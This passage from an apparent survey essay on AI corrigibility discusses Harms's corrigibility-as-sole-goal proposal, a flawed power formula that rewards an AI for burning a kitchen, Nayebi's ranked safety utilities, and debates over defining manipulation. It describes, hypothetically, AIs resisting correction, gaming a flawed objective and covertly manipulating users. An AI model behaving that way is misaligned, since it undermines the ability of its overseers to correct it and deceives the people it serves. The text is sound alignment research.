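His reply works well for shutdown and correction over short periods. An AI can leave its off switch alone and admit its mistakes without knowing what its user would value after years of reflection. The reply works less well for the charity lesson, where the user has no settled wish for the AI to follow. For corrigibility, simplified preferences help a good deal in the short term, but over many years of influence the task comes close to specifying human values in full.

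Even in the short term, someone has to choose who may correct the AI. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that accept updates, but warns that people could use this openness to turn a broadly beneficial AI towards private interests. It therefore calls for care in deciding who may make updates, which updates they may make, and through which channels.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

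Max Harms proposes avoiding much of the specification by making corrigibility an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. In *0. CAST* (2024), Harms argues against training corrigibility as one desirable property among several, because an AI with other goals has reasons to resist corrections that would interfere with them. He also considers corrigibility much simpler than human values, and thinks people would have a better chance of recovering if they got it slightly wrong.

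His attempt to express this in mathematics shows how easily a small specification can go wrong. He measured a person's power as one average score minus another. Both averages score the outcome by a randomly drawn set of values, but the person's request expresses those values in the first and an unrelated set in the second. An AI that follows requests should therefore score well.

Suppose people want either tea or coffee, with equal probability. They assign a utility of 1 to their preferred drink, 0 to the other one and −10 to a burnt-down kitchen. The AI knows both what a person really wants and what the person asks for. In the formula, the person's real wish is always the unrelated one, so it matches the request half the time in the first average and every time in the second.

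| AI's behaviour | Average when the request expresses the values used for judging | Average when it expresses the unrelated values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves the drink requested | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves the drink if the request differs from the real wish, otherwise burns the kitchen | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The arsonist gets the higher score because the formula subtracts its disasters. In real life, people usually ask for what they want, so an AI following the formula would burn the kitchen. Harms announced this flaw in 2025, advised discarding the formula, and noted that other researchers who had read the work hadn't seemed to notice the flaw either. The mistake counts against assuming that a simple idea is easy to write down, though it doesn't show that corrigibility is a bad goal.

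Harms acknowledged from the start that he couldn't formally distinguish manipulation from advice that changes a person's values for the better. As a stopgap, he proposed penalising any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He recognised that this would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. A commenter added that it would stop the AI from protecting people against other manipulators, since without the AI those manipulators would have succeeded. Harms suggested comparing the person's values only with what they would be if the AI paused for a moment. That would let the AI build defences on request, but it still doesn't separate good advice from bad.

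Harms concedes that his formalism requires the AI to develop at least a rough understanding of human values, so that it knows what to leave alone. But the designers don't have to supply a full account of those values beforehand. He would start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else, which is close to using simplified preferences. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that essentially no experimental work had followed his proposal.

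### Five ranked utility functions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives the AI five separate utility functions and weights them so that the task can never outweigh the safety functions. The weights below satisfy the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest side effect that counts is 0.1.

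| Utility function | What it rewards | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a person's approval, instead of acting alone or shutting itself down | 34 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 22 |
| Caution | Keeping the average change in a list of other utility functions low | 21 |
| Task | Doing the job | 1 |

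A side effect of size 0.1 lowers the AI's score by 2.1 points, while the best and worst task results differ by 2 points, so the AI never accepts such a side effect to do better at its task. Nayebi proves that in a single round an AI with these functions waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects. If the AI learns the functions slightly wrong, the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error.

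The proof that people also benefit further assumes that shutting the AI down at the start is acceptable on average, and that the person in charge switches the AI off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown. The design therefore still requires knowledge of human values, which that person has to apply correctly every time. Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good when nobody is vigilant.

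For repeated rounds, the theorem's conditions are much narrower than they look. Let γ be the discount factor, and let M be the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest value. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

The margin for caution is smaller than caution's own weight, and M is more than four times that weight because three other functions have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8. This requires γ to be below 1/9, so the AI must value the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. Wider gaps between the weights don't help, because they also increase M. Agents that plan ahead usually have a γ close to 1, such as the 0.996 in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

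The caution function, which adapts AUP, also needs a reference set. Nayebi suggests including the chance that someone can still shut the AI down and whether its values remain unchanged. The proofs work without any specific list, but sensible behaviour depends on which functions are listed. The caution function measures how well those functions are satisfied, so randomly chosen functions again give the yellow light and the war the same average change of 1/3. With a weight of 21, each receives a 7-point penalty, so the AI would refuse to turn on the light as firmly as it would refuse to start the war.

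Nayebi presents the design as avoiding an "ill-defined human utility oracle". That is fair for the off switch, since a designer can specify a working switch without a theory of the good life. The published version, from February 2026, describes the design as a guide to what designers should estimate, not as a ready-made solution for language models. Truthfulness remains a weak point. Every photograph the valet chooses is genuine, so a biased selection still gets a perfect score for truthfulness. Nayebi relies on the caution function to block true statements that lead people towards irreversible outcomes. That works only if the harm affects something on the list, and an unfair will wouldn't affect anything on a list of switches and power supplies.

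### Manipulation and explanation

Armstrong has argued that no value-free definition separates manipulation from explanation. An AI that honestly wants someone to understand a complicated matter will simplify it, leave out details, choose an order and stress whatever helps. A manipulator does the same things. Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't rule out manipulation, because it can mislead someone by selecting which true facts to present, or by presenting all of them in a particular order. According to Armstrong, the only difference is whether the listener ends up understanding the matter better. But rewarding an AI for improving someone's understanding rewards it for producing a particular state of mind, which is what a rule against manipulation was supposed to prevent.

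Choosing a baseline doesn't remove the judgement either. Suppose a designer penalises a news recommender whenever its users' opinions differ from what they would have been without it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that users might have become more polarised on their own. To avoid the penalty, the system would then have to let them become more polarised, or even help them do so, and the designer would have implicitly treated that polarisation as acceptable.

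People's wishes about how their own preferences should change could supply the missing standard. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress the importance of these wishes and distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommender systems learn them. Someone who hopes to enjoy classical music could then accept a gradual series of recommendations that would annoy someone else. These wishes are only part of a person's values, but people disagree about them and often haven't settled their own, so the argument from vases and air currents gives little reason to think they are easier to specify than the whole.

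On 11 May 2026, Steven Byrnes published a more pessimistic view in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will is the start of a chain of causes. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But every desire has earlier causes, and an AI that can predict how each remark will affect someone has less and less use for tracing an act to one person's will. Byrnes suspects that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility have no precise definition useful for alignment.

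Byrnes considers several replacements. Penalising large effects fails because good advice can change a life as much as brainwashing. Requiring the AI not to care what people end up believing is more promising, but he thinks it would make the AI a poor teacher, and he wants one that notices when people are confused and keeps looking for a better explanation. Copying human judgements about which conversations are acceptable would work in ordinary cases, but an AI with a strong goal of its own could gradually shift those judgements.

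Commenters objected that some cases are clear. One defined deception without mentioning free will: A tells B something false or incomplete, B predictably forms a wrong belief, and B acts on it in a way that serves A. Another proposed telling the AI not to do anything its user would regard as manipulation, and to report borderline cases. A critic replied that an AI with some other aim would look for ways to influence the user that the user didn't recognise as manipulation. Byrnes presents his conclusion as a current guess about AI whose motivation resembles a human brain's, and declines to comment on language models.

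The objectors are right that a useful rule doesn't need a perfect boundary. Armstrong himself thinks designers can ban extreme practices, and that the bans will work better if the AI has limited abilities and values close to ours. A ban on lies and threats may be enough for an AI that filters spam. But if an AI spends years advising people on what to value, a short list of banned practices leaves the important choices open, and the designer still has to ask which changes in a person are good.
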